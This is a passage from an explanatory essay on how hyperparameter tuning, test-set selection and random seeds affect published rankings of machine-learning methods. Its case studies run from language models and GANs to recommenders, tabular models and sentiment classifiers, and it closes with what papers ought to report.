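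These are the authors' own answers, so they are probably too favourable. At NeurIPS 2019, another conference, 38.8% of submissions claimed to share their code, but the figure fell to 27.7% when at least one reviewer had to confirm it. If authors exaggerate about search ranges to the same degree, the true share would still be about 36%, far above the 8% of 2018, so reporting probably did improve. It then seems to have levelled off, as the answers hardly changed from one conference to the next.

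It is hard to tell what has happened since, because the current checklist has a single question covering the experimental setup, the hyperparameter search and the best settings, and a "yes" could refer to any of them. The organisers now publish the completed checklists alongside accepted papers, as ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, collected 3,214 of them and found many careless answers. For example, 50 of the 1,809 main-track checklists stated that no computational experiments were run, but had a "yes" to a question about how they were run.

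None of the hyperparameter questions is specifically about baselines, although baseline tuning matters most for a ranking. *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction*, the audit of bug-prediction papers described earlier, did check this and reports that 78% of the papers gave no information about how they tuned their baselines. Shehzad and Jannach (2023), in *Everyone's a Winner! On Hyperparameter Tuning of Recommendation Models*, found much the same in 21 papers on recommender systems from five conferences held in 2022. Only two papers gave the search ranges and final settings for every method and dataset, and six gave no information about the baselines' settings. About half shared code, but none of that code included the baselines or the hyperparameter search. These gaps in documentation don't prove that the baselines were poorly tuned in either set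 of papers.

### Scores below the published record

The graph-learning leaderboard that Ritzert presented in November 2026 gives more direct evidence, because it compares scores instead of descriptions. Ritzert started from a few well-known papers and followed citations in both directions, keeping peer-reviewed papers on graph learning whose source files were online. Language models then extracted the scores from the results tables into a database, which by 15 October held 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 papers. When checked against ten papers that Ritzert annotated by hand, 99.2% of the extracted results were correct, but the models missed more than a third of the results they should have found.

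This is the source of the earlier figure that 67.1% of papers list at least one result significantly below the existing record for the same method. Only 16.8% of individual results fall below the earlier record. The share of papers can be much higher because each paper lists many results. If the low results were spread at random, a paper with six comparable results would have a 67% chance of containing at least one.

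Ritzert also measured how much difference the better scores would make. Let p be the score in the paper, b the best score on record for the same method, and s the score of the current leader on that dataset. The share of the distance to the leader that disappears when b replaces p is

|p − b| / |p − s|

If one paper reports 80% for a method, another paper got 85% with the same method, and the leader has 90%, the higher score closes half of the gap between the low score and the leader. For 38.5% of the low scores, the higher score closed at least half of the gap.

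This varied a lot between datasets. On citation networks, 26.2% of the low scores would move at least halfway to the leader, compared with 75.0% on the newer Long Range Graph Benchmark. The paper that introduced this benchmark reported a low score for a simple graph convolutional network, but that network now holds the record on one of the benchmark's datasets. A 2023 re-evaluation that Ritzert co-wrote had already found that low baseline scores exaggerated the advantage of transformers on this benchmark.

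Some of the apparent shortfalls aren't real. Ritzert matched methods by name, so a better score may come from a version of the method with extra connections or inputs. The best of many published scores for a popular method is also likely to be partly luck, and Ritzert didn't correct for this. If neither paper gave a standard deviation, Ritzert counted any difference as significant. But the language models missed some results, and these may include better scores that would have exposed more shortfalls.

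A low baseline score doesn't make a paper's conclusion false, because the new method may beat a higher baseline score too. Ritzert doesn't count how many conclusions would change. However, in 57.3% of the papers that use Cornell, a small dataset of web pages, every graph method reported scores below the best recorded result for a plain neural network that ignores the links between pages. This comparison uses today's record, which many of those researchers couldn't have known about.

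### Three fields where retuning changed the order

Checking whether a ranking is wrong usually requires rerunning the methods. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) reran the LSTM and two networks with better published results, the recurrent highway network (RHN) and NAS, which was designed by an automated search.

They compared networks with equal numbers of parameters and used Bayesian optimisation to tune six or seven settings for each, including the learning rate and several dropout rates. One search, for a four-layer LSTM, took about 1,500 trials. The scores below are test perplexities on Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 60 means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing between 60 equally likely ones.

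| Network | Best earlier result at a similar size | After tuning | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 10.7 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 | 3.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 4.3 |

The LSTM went from last to first because it improved by far the most. Melis and colleagues suggest that the RHN gained less because its inventors had already tuned it during development.

The LSTM's lead over NAS is less secure than its lead over the RHN. The LSTM leads NAS by 1.4 points, and Melis and colleagues consider a gap of 1 point reliable, but the LSTM's best score comes from a network with four layers, and they tested NAS with only one. With one layer each, the LSTM scored 59.5 and NAS 59.7, which is a tie. On Wikitext-2, a dataset about twice as large, the LSTM beat NAS by 3.9 points with one layer each.

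Earlier papers had produced their Wikitext-2 results with settings borrowed from another dataset, which can make a model score worse. A one-layer LSTM scored 76.3 on Wikitext-2 with settings tuned on Penn Treebank and 65.9 with settings tuned on Wikitext-2 itself (lower is better). This difference of 10.4 points is larger than the gap between any two of the three tuned networks.

Retuning didn't overturn the ranking on a third dataset, where the networks predict one character at a time. The LSTM and the RHN tied at 1.30 bits per character, worse than the 1.27 originally published for the RHN. Melis and colleagues had trained for only about a tenth as long, so their re-evaluation probably put both networks at a disadvantage.

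The main conclusion has held up well. Another team working at the same time got an LSTM to a perplexity of 57.3 on Penn Treebank, slightly better than Melis and colleagues' result. Later work kept improving LSTMs on small datasets. *Circling Back to Recurrent Models of Language* (2022) reported bits per character on Penn Treebank 1% to 2% lower than earlier results for the same LSTM variant, the Mogrifier LSTM. By then most language modelling had moved to transformers, so the choice between these three networks no longer mattered much.

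The tuning problem also appeared in comparisons of new optimisers with AdamW, and it affects research on training data. Researchers often judge a dataset of instructions and answers by fine-tuning a model on it. *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data* (2025) found that arbitrary hyperparameters could lead to arbitrary conclusions about which dataset was better.

A similar re-evaluation covered generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train one network to generate images and another to tell them apart from real ones. In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017), Lucic and colleagues compared several versions by FID, which measures how far the statistics of the generated images are from those of real images. They first tried 100 random configurations of each version over wide ranges, then 50 more from narrower ranges chosen by hand after a wide search on one dataset.

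Over much of the range of scores, a worse GAN with a large tuning budget could beat a better one with a small budget. Dodge and colleagues list this GAN study among several that found competing methods comparable. Even 100 trials leave some doubt about the ranking at large budgets, because under Lourie and colleagues' rule of 6.25 trials for each trial of budget, they reliably bound only the first 16 points of a tuning curve.

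A follow-up, *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (2018), compared methods at different tuning budgets. It simulated a researcher who tries settings recommended in recent papers before exploring new ones, and averaged the best FID at each budget over 1,000 simulations. A gradient penalty sometimes improved the images, but it added a hyperparameter, so good results took more trials to find. Image generation has since moved mostly to diffusion models, so these rankings are now mainly of historical interest.

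Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues began re-evaluating neural recommender systems in 2019 and published a larger study in 2021. They found that older and often simpler methods almost always beat the latest models, according to a summary in *Top-N Recommendation Algorithms* (2022). The newer models may have looked better in earlier comparisons because the baselines were poorly tuned or because strong baselines were left out.

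Shehzad and Jannach isolated the effect of tuning. They took seven neural recommenders and ran each with arbitrary settings picked by hand from plausible ranges. They then tuned all seven with the same kind of search that Yogatama and Smith had used, for 10 to 50 trials depending on the cost of each model. The datasets cover film ratings, music ratings and trust between members of a review site. The scores are nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when items the user likes appear near the top of a list of ten:

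| Recommender | Films | Music | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best tuned neural model | 0.300 | 0.056 | 0.149 |
| Worst tuned neural model | 0.100 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Best untuned neural model | 0.071 | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| Most popular items for everyone | 0.162 | 0.013 | 0.045 |
| Linear model (EASE) | 0.343 | 0.086 | 0.164 |

On every dataset, the worst of the seven models after tuning beat the best of them without tuning. The inventor of any one of them could therefore have reported a new state of the art by tuning only that model.

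This is better evidence of what can happen than of what usually does. Even the best untuned model did worse than recommending the most popular items to every user. Real baselines normally use settings that worked for someone, even if on other data, and a reviewer would probably notice if six modern recommenders all did worse than a popularity list.

The result for EASE, in the last row of the table, is more worrying for the field. EASE is a linear model with one important hyperparameter, and it beat all seven tuned neural models on all three datasets. Even with that hyperparameter chosen at random, it would have ranked around the middle of the tuned models. More trials might have helped the neural models, since Shehzad and Jannach tuned them only as far as their demonstration required. But researchers who compare new neural recommenders only with other neural ones could miss a better method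 that is also much easier to tune.

Conferences have responded by creating tracks for reproducibility studies, but Berling and Svahn (2025) describe hyperparameter tuning in the field as often underreported or inconsistently applied.

### Tuned models against pretrained ones on tabular data

In the newest large comparison, *Beyond IID* (June 2026), only some of the methods need tuning. The paper tests eight traditional methods, including boosted trees and neural networks, against three pretrained models on prediction from tables, such as spotting fraud in a list of transactions. The pretrained models take the training table as part of their input and predict the missing labels without adjusting any parameters for the new dataset.

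The researchers selected the benchmark's 142 datasets from 1,128 candidates. They ran the traditional methods with default settings, then with the best of 25 random configurations, and finally as ensembles that combined the predictions of several configurations. They used the pretrained models without changes. Computing for the whole benchmark cost about $50,000.

With default settings, the pretrained models did best on average. Tuning and ensembling helped the traditional methods substantially, and neural networks such as RealMLP gained the most. After that, the pretrained models still did best on small datasets, but the traditional methods did better on tables with more than 100,000 rows and on grouped data, where the test examples come from groups, such as hospitals or countries, that are absent from the training data. A pretrained model was significantly better than every traditional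 method on half of the 142 datasets and tied with the best traditional method on another 20%.

The result for large tables is partly an artefact. Two of the pretrained models couldn't handle the 22 largest datasets at an acceptable cost or within their design limits, so the benchmark gave them the score of an untuned random forest. But two pretrained models that could handle these datasets, TabICLv2 and the newer TabPFN-3, both fell far behind the traditional methods.

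I'm less sure about grouped data. By default, the benchmark removes the column that identifies the group if examples in the same group can have different labels. When the researchers kept the column, the order of the models changed a lot (the rank correlation was 0.43, where 1 means no change), and the pretrained model TabPFN-2.6 improved substantially. They conclude that their preprocessing put TabPFN-2.6 at a disadvantage. So this fixed setting accounts for some of its poor performance on grouped data, although most models did better with the column removed.

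The traditional methods are probably under-tuned as well. After 25 random trials, as many as 11% of configurations could plausibly be better than the best one found, by the same calculation used earlier for 50 trials. More tuning could therefore widen the traditional methods' lead on large tables and reverse some of the pretrained models' narrower wins. Fine-tuning the pretrained models might have the opposite effect, but the benchmark didn't test it.

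### Why these cases don't give a failure rate

These examples don't show that most published rankings are wrong. Retuning a whole set of methods takes a lot of compute, so researchers are more likely to do it when they already doubt a result. A study that overturns a famous claim is also easier to publish than one that confirms it.

A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a share q of all published rankings is false, and a false ranking is k times as likely as a true one to end up in a published re-evaluation. The share of false rankings among the re-evaluations is then

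kq / (kq + 1 − q)

If 10% of rankings are false, and false rankings are 5 times as likely as true ones to be re-evaluated, then 36% of the re-evaluated rankings will be false. If they are 10 times as likely, 53% will be false, and readers who saw only the re-evaluations would think that about half of the literature was wrong rather than a tenth.

The studies in this section differ in how selective they are. Shehzad and Jannach deliberately built a case in which any model could win, so their experiment doesn't show how often this happens. Melis and colleagues chose the RHN and NAS because of their impressive published results, and record scores are more likely than ordinary ones to be partly due to luck or extra tuning. *Beyond IID* chose models that had done well on earlier leaderboards, so it is a better test of current methods, but it still doesn't sample published claims.

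Ritzert's collection comes closest to a representative sample, because it includes papers whether or not anyone had questioned them. But it covers only one field, and it shows how often papers contain low scores, not how often their rankings are false. The LoRA audit has a similar limit. Estimating the rate of false rankings would require drawing published comparisons at random and retuning every method in them, which none of these studies did.

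In some fields, the true rate could also be higher than the re-evaluations suggest. Researchers can rerun a small language model or a recommender 50 times, but hardly anyone can do the same for a model that takes weeks to train on thousands of processors. The comparisons that need the most compute are therefore the least likely to be checked, and the original researchers were also least able to tune the baselines in them.

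## When does a ranking survive more tuning?

Nobody knows what share of published rankings is false, but a reader can often work out how badly tuned a baseline would have to be to make a particular ranking wrong. If a table puts method A ahead of method B by G points, then by the identity for reported gaps, B is really better only if its tuning shortfall exceeds A's by more than G.

A 14-point lead is much more likely to survive more tuning than a half-point lead, which could easily disappear. Even the PiSSA paper's settings, which hurt LoRA badly, skewed the paper's comparison by only 7 points.

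### Sentiment classification now

In 2015, tuned logistic regression was less than a point behind the sequential CNN on the Amazon and IMDB reviews. Today the alternatives are pretrained language models. BERT is trained to predict hidden words in a large body of text, and RoBERTa is a successor trained for longer on more text. Researchers then fine-tune these models on labelled reviews.

Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves (2025), in *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification*, compared both kinds of method on the same ten-fold splits, along with larger models such as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. These are some of the macro-F1 scores, in percent:

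| Dataset | Average words | Logistic regression | RoBERTa | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford sentiment | 19 | 79.1 | 93.2 | 96.5 |
| Film review sentences | 21 | 77.0 | 89.0 | 93.6 |
| Yelp reviews | 132 | 94.9 | 97.9 | 99.4 |

The pretrained models didn't win by getting more tuning. RoBERTa was tried in four configurations, all with the same learning rate, and Llama in one. Logistic regression was tried with four values of C, none above 1. That range looks too narrow, since Yogatama and Smith's best values were all 10 or more. But Cunha and colleagues also searched a linear SVM's C up to 8,192, and the SVM scored within 0.3 points of logistic regression on all three datasets.

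Better features would help a little. The best linear results described earlier for the Stanford sentences were around 83%, about 4 points higher, though on a different split. That is still 10 points below RoBERTa and 13 below Llama, and no published tuning result for a linear classifier comes close to closing the gap. No value of C can give an n-gram classifier information about words missing from its training sentences. A long review contains more words that the classifier saw in training, which may be why the gap is much smaller on Yelp.

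On IMDB reviews, which are also long, the settings matter more relative to the gap between methods. *A Comparative Analysis of Classical Machine Learning and Deep Learning Approaches* (2026) reports 85.2% for logistic regression with tf-idf features, while Mesnil and colleagues had reached 91.87% with rescaled n-grams in 2014. The 2026 paper also reports 61.1% for naive Bayes, which it attributes to the method's assumption that words are independent. But Wang and Manning's naive Bayes made the same assumption and scored 83.55% with single words, so the low score probably has another cause.

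RoBERTa's scores on IMDB vary as well. *From TF-IDF to Transformers* (Shanto, Yadav and Panth, 2026) reports 93.02%, *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) reports a macro-F1 of 95.14%, and *The Document Vectors Using Cosine Similarity Revisited* (Zhang and Arefyev, 2022) reports 95.79%. RoBERTa's lead over logistic regression could look like 1 point or more than 10, depending on which scores we compare. The best score for each gives a lead of about 4 points, although the papers don't all use the same test reviews.

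The stronger method can lose if it is set up badly, even when the true gap is large. Scherp, Diera and colleagues' survey *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?* (2022, since updated to cover methods up to May 2026) collected results on the film review sentences. Published accuracies for the same BERT model ranged from 76.1% to 86.9%. A linear SVM with default settings scored 77.4%, higher than the worst BERT result. The paper with that BERT result doesn't give its learning rate, and Scherp and colleagues suspect it was too high.

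Reusens, Stevens and colleagues, in *Evaluating Text Classification*, tuned every method on 20 datasets and found no significant difference overall between logistic regression and RoBERTa. Their average covers five kinds of task. Logistic regression ranked first for fake news and topics. For film reviews, RoBERTa's F1 was higher than logistic regression's by 0.06 on IMDB, 0.10 on the Stanford data and 0.13 on the review sentences. On a small set of customer reviews, RoBERTa scored 0.56 and logistic regression 0.74. Reusens and colleagues attribute this result to the imbalance between the classes, and it would be a poor guide to what RoBERTa can do with better settings.

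### Where linear classifiers still compete

On some other text tasks, linear classifiers are much closer to pretrained models. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Classifier*, re-examined a benchmark of legal documents. They ran linear SVMs on single-word tf-idf features, and in one version they also adjusted the score that each label needs before the classifier assigns it. They then ran BERT with a hyperparameter search. The scores below are micro-F1, which pools all the label decisions, in percent:

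| Documents | SVM | SVM, adjusted thresholds | BERT, earlier paper | BERT, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights cases, task A | 64.0 | 68.6 | 71.2 | 61.9 |
| Human rights cases, task B | 72.8 | 76.1 | 79.7 | 69.8 |
| US Supreme Court opinions | 78.1 | 78.9 | 68.3 | 67.1 |
| EU laws | 72.0 | 74.7 | 71.4 | 70.8 |
| Contract clauses | 86.4 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 87.0 |
| Terms of service | 94.9 | 95.1 | 95.6 | 95.4 |

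The two BERT columns differ by more than 9 points on the human rights cases because of how long documents were handled, not because of the hyperparameter search. BERT normally reads only the first 512 tokens of a document, but the earlier paper split each case into 64 segments and used a second network to combine them. When Lin and colleagues did the same, they reproduced the earlier scores. This choice determined whether BERT or the SVM with adjusted thresholds ranked first.

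The SVM's win on Supreme Court opinions is better supported, because the earlier BERT run had already used the segments on that dataset. Versions of BERT pretrained on legal text came closer, scoring up to 76.6%. Lin and colleagues suggest that linear methods did well because these documents are fairly long and contain enough informative words. None of the six tasks is sentiment classification, so the results don't conflict with the large gaps above.

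A paper from a 2026 student workshop shows how results in the same table can deserve different amounts of trust. Thakar, Abu Sheha and Thompson (2026), in *Sentiment Analysis of Yelp Review Dataset*, sorted 21,000 Yelp reviews into positive, neutral and negative:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 80.1 |
| Linear SVM | 76.1 |
| Logistic regression | 76.0 |
| CNN | 74.7 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 73.3 |
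| GRU | 34.1 |
| LSTM | 33.6 |
| Simple recurrent network | 33.6 |

The last three did no better than guessing among three classes, which Thakar and colleagues attribute to the hyperparameters. They had tuned the linear classifiers by cross-validation but trained all five networks with the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data. A likely cause is that they padded short reviews to 200 words by adding blanks at the end. A network that reads forwards processes these blanks last and may lose information from the review. The bidirectional LSTM, which also reads backwards and so finishes on real words, trained successfully.

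This isn't evidence that an LSTM can't classify Yelp reviews. The SVM's 1.4-point lead over the CNN is also within sampling error on about 6,300 test reviews, and tuning the CNN could reverse it. RoBERTa's 4-point lead over the SVM is beyond sampling error. The linear classifiers were limited to 5,000 words and might have done better with more, but to catch up, they would need to gain 4 points more from better settings than RoBERTa would.

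### Tuning every method on the test set

Choosing settings by test score introduces a different error, making a method look better than it is. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured this for eight neural networks on each of five datasets. In each run, they drew a new data split, trained one network with 30 random configurations, and recorded every validation and test score. They then picked one configuration by validation score and one by test score, and compared their test accuracy. They did 30 runs per network on each dataset, training 36,000 models in total.

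The table gives the average inflation in percentage points, as a range over the eight networks. The last two columns count the networks that overtook another one, first when only that network's settings came from the test set and then when everyone's did:

| Dataset | Inflation | Overtook, one tuned on test | Overtook, all tuned on test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D (digit-like signals) | 0.72–1.56 | 3 | 0 |
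| CIFAR-10 (images) | 0.08–0.18 | 1 | 0 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 1.26–2.81 | 5 | 0 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 0.99–1.58 | 5 | 1 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 0.20–0.85 | 4 | 1 |

Unequal treatment changed the position of 18 of the 40 networks, while equal treatment changed the position of only two, both of which swapped places with a near-tied neighbour. The best network stayed the same on every dataset. CIFAR-10 adds little to this finding because its networks were mostly too far apart in performance for tuning to reorder them.

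Two of the MRPC networks show why it helps to tune models the same way. With settings chosen on validation data, a small DeBERTa model scored 86.23% and RoBERTa 85.96%. Choosing settings on the test set instead added 0.99 points to DeBERTa's score and 1.18 to RoBERTa's. Because these gains are similar, DeBERTa still leads by 0.09 points if both models are tuned on the test set, but RoBERTa leads by 0.90 if only RoBERTa is.

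Equal treatment here means using the same search procedure for every method. Using the same settings favoured PiSSA over LoRA. Even the same search procedure protects a ranking less well against under-tuning than against test-set inflation. The inflation comes from lucky scores among good configurations, and luck raises the scores of similar networks by similar amounts. But some methods are much harder to tune than others, so the same search can leave them further below their best performance.

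The finding also depends on averaging over 30 runs. In a single run on MRPC, switching every network from validation to test-set tuning reordered an average of 3.6 of the 28 pairs of networks. Most papers have only one such run to report. But two runs that both tuned on validation data disagreed on 7.2 pairs, so the data split and other randomness changed the ranking more than test-set tuning did. Fregonara and colleagues also tested only random search with small budgets, and a search that learns from earlier test scores might inflate the results more.

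### How much is only noise?

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) separated these sources of variation on five tasks, including sentiment classification with BERT. For each source, such as the initial weights or the sample of data, they trained 200 times, varying only that source. They also repeated each hyperparameter search 20 times, with up to 200 trials per search.

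The sample of data caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, and repeating the hyperparameter search caused about as much as changing the weights. Bouthillier and colleagues had made sure that their search spaces contained good settings, so they measured the chance variation that remains after a thorough search. That variation is much smaller than the loss from not searching, or from searching a space without good settings.

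Running more seeds with one set of tuned hyperparameters removes only part of this noise. If a single run has variance V and the runs have an average correlation of ρ because they share those settings, the variance of their mean over k runs is

V/k + ((k − 1)/k)ρV

With ρ = 0.5 and k = 100, this is 0.505V, about the same as for two fully independent repetitions, each with its own search. Bouthillier and colleagues found something similar in practice. Without repeating the search, averaging over 100 different sets of initial weights was at most about as precise as averaging two complete repetitions. When they also varied the data and the other sources of randomness, the average was as precise as one from 2 to 100 complete repetitions, depending on the task.

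In newer measurements, the effect of the random seed depended heavily on the model and the task. In a small simulation in *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026), randomness in training accounted for 55% of the evaluation noise for a neural network, 1% for an ensemble of 200 trees and none for ridge regression, which always gives the same answer on the same data. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned a language model with five seeds and found that the variance in accuracy was 0.24 on one task and 18.22 on another. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) also fine-tuned a language model and found that the variation from changing the seed was about twice the sampling error on a 1,000-question test.

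By contrast, Valdes Gonzalez's fine-tuned sentiment models varied by at most 0.26 points over three seeds. This variation is far too small to explain RoBERTa's 4-point lead on IMDB, although it could reorder two nearly tied pretrained models. Turan et al. (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, likewise found that rankings become unstable mainly when the leaders are close.

*Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think* (Klüttermann et al., 2026) studied methods for spotting unusual data points and found that the choice of hyperparameters and the number of datasets changed the rankings far more than the seeds did. Most methods came first under at least one benchmark set-up, but choosing a favourable benchmark couldn't easily make consistently weak methods competitive.

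### A record that tuning couldn't explain

Some scores are misleading for reasons other than tuning or noise. In 2019, Thongtan and Phienthrakul reported 97.42% accuracy on IMDB, a record that large pretrained models still hadn't beaten three years later. Their logistic regression classifier used two sets of features for each review, one learned by a neural network and the other made of n-grams rescaled using naive Bayes.

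Zhang and Arefyev found that the two sets came from files that listed the reviews in different orders. The code joined them line by line, so each example usually combined features from two different reviews. Because both files kept positive and negative reviews in separate blocks, the two reviews always had the same label.

Pairing features from different reviews with the same label made the test easier. A classifier using either set of features alone misclassified fewer than 10% of reviews, usually with low confidence. A difficult positive review therefore tended to get an obviously positive partner, whose features decided the prediction. When both sets come from the same review, they are more likely to fail together. Pairing new reviews by label would require already knowing their labels.

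With the features matched correctly, accuracy fell to 93.68%, about 2 points below RoBERTa. Adding the n-grams improved the learned features by only 0.55 points, not the 4.29 originally reported. To confirm the cause, Zhang and Arefyev paired reviews at random within each class, in both the training and test sets, and got 97.43% accuracy. When they paired reviews at random regardless of class, accuracy was 91.64%.

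## What makes a comparison fair, and how should a published table be read?

Treating every method the same sounds like an easy remedy for uneven tuning, but researchers mean at least four different things by it. Each answers a different question:

| What is equal | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Number of trials | Which method scores higher after n tries within these ranges? |
| Computing time | Which method scores higher for someone with this much hardware and time? |
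| Each method at its best | Which method has the higher attainable score? |
| Each method at its defaults | Which method works better for someone who doesn't tune? |

The answers can differ even when they come from the same runs. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, ran 100 configurations of each of four optimisers on nine training tasks. One was DiLoCo, which takes a series of AdamW steps and then a momentum step based on their combined effect. A run's score is the time allowed for the task divided by the time the run needs to reach a target, so higher is faster. For runs that missed the target, they estimated the time from the curve so far, and gave a zero if it was more than twice the allowance. These are averages over the nine tasks:

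| Optimiser | Settings tuned | Median configuration | Best single configuration for all tasks | Best configuration for each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 4 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| NAdamW | 3 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| Muon | 5 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 1.97 |
| AdEMAMix | 7 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 1.40 |

DiLoCo is the best choice for someone who can run only a few random trials, and Muon is the best for someone who can search separately on every task. NAdamW is best if one configuration has to be used for every task, although its lead over Muon in that case is small enough to be due to chance.

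### How each standard can mislead

When two methods get the same number of trials, the one with the better-chosen search space has an advantage. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* shows this with two hyperparameter searches for the same method, AdamW. One search used narrow ranges for the learning rate and weight decay. The other used much wider ranges that contained the narrow ones, and also varied the momentum. With 20 trials each, the narrow search did better on all eight tasks. On one ImageNet network its typical error was 22.0%, against 23.6% for the wide search. Only about two of the wide search's 20 trials fall inside the narrow ranges. A researcher could therefore truthfully report 20 trials for both a baseline and a new method, yet favour the new method by giving it the narrow ranges and the baseline the wide ones.

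Counting time instead of trials accounts for some methods taking much longer to run. *DeepOBS* (2019), an earlier optimiser benchmark, calls for equal computing budgets, particularly when methods have different numbers of hyperparameters. But running time also depends on how the method is programmed. In the 2026 results from Kasimbeg and colleagues, Muon's benchmark score rose from 0.383 to 0.423 with the same hyperparameters when the code split the matrix calculations between processors instead of repeating them on each one.

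Time comparisons can also mislead if researchers tuned the methods for different goals. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* describes two AdamW runs on ImageNet, one planned for 233,333 steps and the other for 186,666. Their median errors were 22.6% and 22.7%, so the shorter schedule alone made training 20% faster with almost no loss of accuracy. Researchers who tune a new optimiser for speed and compare it with a baseline tuned for accuracy may find a similar speed-up even if the new optimiser is no better.

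Comparing each method at its best gets closest to what most readers want to know, but nobody can be sure they have found the best configuration. Familiar methods also have an advantage, because years of use have shown people where to search. Dodge and colleagues point out that there is often no way to measure how much this experience has narrowed the search ranges. New methods can also have a hidden advantage. Someone who tries 1,000 ideas on a few tasks and publishes the one that works "without much tuning" did the tuning before running the experiments in the paper.

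Default settings may suit one task and fail on the next. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* reports results for 100 configurations of each of four optimisers on eight tasks. Each configuration did at least 17% worse, in relative terms, on at least one task than the best configuration found for that task. Small changes to a network can also change which optimiser does better. On one image network, Nesterov momentum had an error of 3.8% and AdamW 4.1%. Changing how far the network's filters move at each step in its last block raised Nesterov's error to 7.3%, but AdamW's only to 4.2%. Adding a learning-rate warm-up brought Nesterov back to 3.8%, so the winner on the altered network depended on whether the default recipe included a warm-up.

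### Is ease of tuning part of a method's merit?

Tuning takes a lot of compute, and a table of best scores doesn't show how much tuning each method needed. Sivaprasad, Mai and colleagues argue in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* that benchmarks should take this into account. They define an optimiser as an update rule together with a probability distribution over its hyperparameters, so anyone who proposes an optimiser should also say where to search for hyperparameter values. They compare optimisers by their expected best score after each number of random hyperparameter trials.

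To avoid picking ranges by hand for each task, they first searched very wide ranges, kept the configurations that came within 20% of the best result on their task, and fitted a single distribution for each hyperparameter to those configurations. With these distributions, Adam with only its learning rate tuned was the most likely of the main candidates to come first at every budget. Variants of SGD were about 20% worse at small budgets and 10% worse at large ones. Tuning Adam's other settings as well left it 2% to 3% behind even at large budgets, although tuning more settings can't lower its best attainable score.

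An optimiser that is easier to tune doesn't necessarily reach a higher accuracy. Sivaprasad and colleagues accept this, and say a benchmark has to measure both ease of tuning and attainable accuracy. An optimiser that gave the same terrible result with every setting would be the easiest of all to tune. In their experiments, SGD variants were the better choice on two tasks once there were enough trials. The finding that Adam is easier to tune is useful to someone who can run only ten trials, but it isn't evidence that Adam trains more accurate networks.

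Ease of tuning also depends on the distributions from which hyperparameter values are drawn. Sivaprasad and colleagues fitted theirs largely on the tasks they then used for the comparison, and didn't count that preliminary search in any optimiser's tuning budget. They argue that the distributions can be reused, which is a fair reason if they work on new tasks. On a very different task, every optimiser might need more trials, and Adam's advantage could be larger or smaller.

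### When one method had more trials

Few published comparisons meet any of these standards exactly. Dodge and colleagues give a rule for the common case where the budgets differ. If the method with the smaller budget wins, we can trust the result, because more trials can't lower the winner's best validation score. If the method with the larger budget wins, the reason could be the method, the budget or both. They mention the LSTM that Melis and colleagues tuned for about 1,500 trials. If a new network beats that LSTM with a smaller budget, we can call it better, but if it loses, we can't conclude anything.

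This rule is limited because more trials for the losing method can still overturn the result, although more trials for the winner can't. In the invented example from the discussion of tuning curves, method A's expected best after four trials is slightly higher than method B's after eight, so A wins on average with half the budget, even though B's best configuration is 4 points better than A's.

The rule also works only if the search spaces are comparable. In the dispute over SGD and adaptive optimisers, ten times as many trials wouldn't have closed the gap, because the original search space didn't include the settings that closed it. Dodge and colleagues admit that an equal number of trials doesn't make a comparison fair when the spaces differ, and a smaller number doesn't either.

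If a method wins with a smaller tuning budget, extra tuning can't explain the win, but the losing method may still have had too little. If the method with the larger budget wins, a tuning curve, which plots the expected best score against the number of trials, can sometimes rule out extra tuning as the reason. It does so if the winner's expected best score is still better at the loser's budget.

### What a paper should report

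A reader can make these checks only if the paper contains the necessary information. The checklist from Dodge and colleagues asks for the following, among other things:

| Information | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| Range for each hyperparameter | Is the best value at the edge, so that better ones may lie beyond it? |
| Number of trials | Did the methods have similar budgets? |
| Rule for choosing the winner | Did the test set influence the choice? |
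| Validation score for each test score | Does a new implementation match the old one? |
| Spread of scores, or expected best score at each budget | Would a different budget change the ranking? |

Reporting the validation score matters because leaderboards often show only test scores, so anyone reimplementing a method has to use up test evaluations to find out whether the code works. *On the Effect of Hyperparameters in Language Modeling for Computational Linguistics* (2026) found that hyperparameters could reverse the ranking of language models, and it recommends that future work also report the spread of scores. All of this information is most useful when papers also give it for the baselines, which they rarely do.

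Cooper and colleagues add that researchers should explain why they chose their ranges, not just list them, and should decide how sceptical to be for the task at hand, since no single safeguard suits every comparison. They also warn against relying on reproducibility, because a second team that reruns the published code with the published ranges will get the same ranking even if it is wrong.

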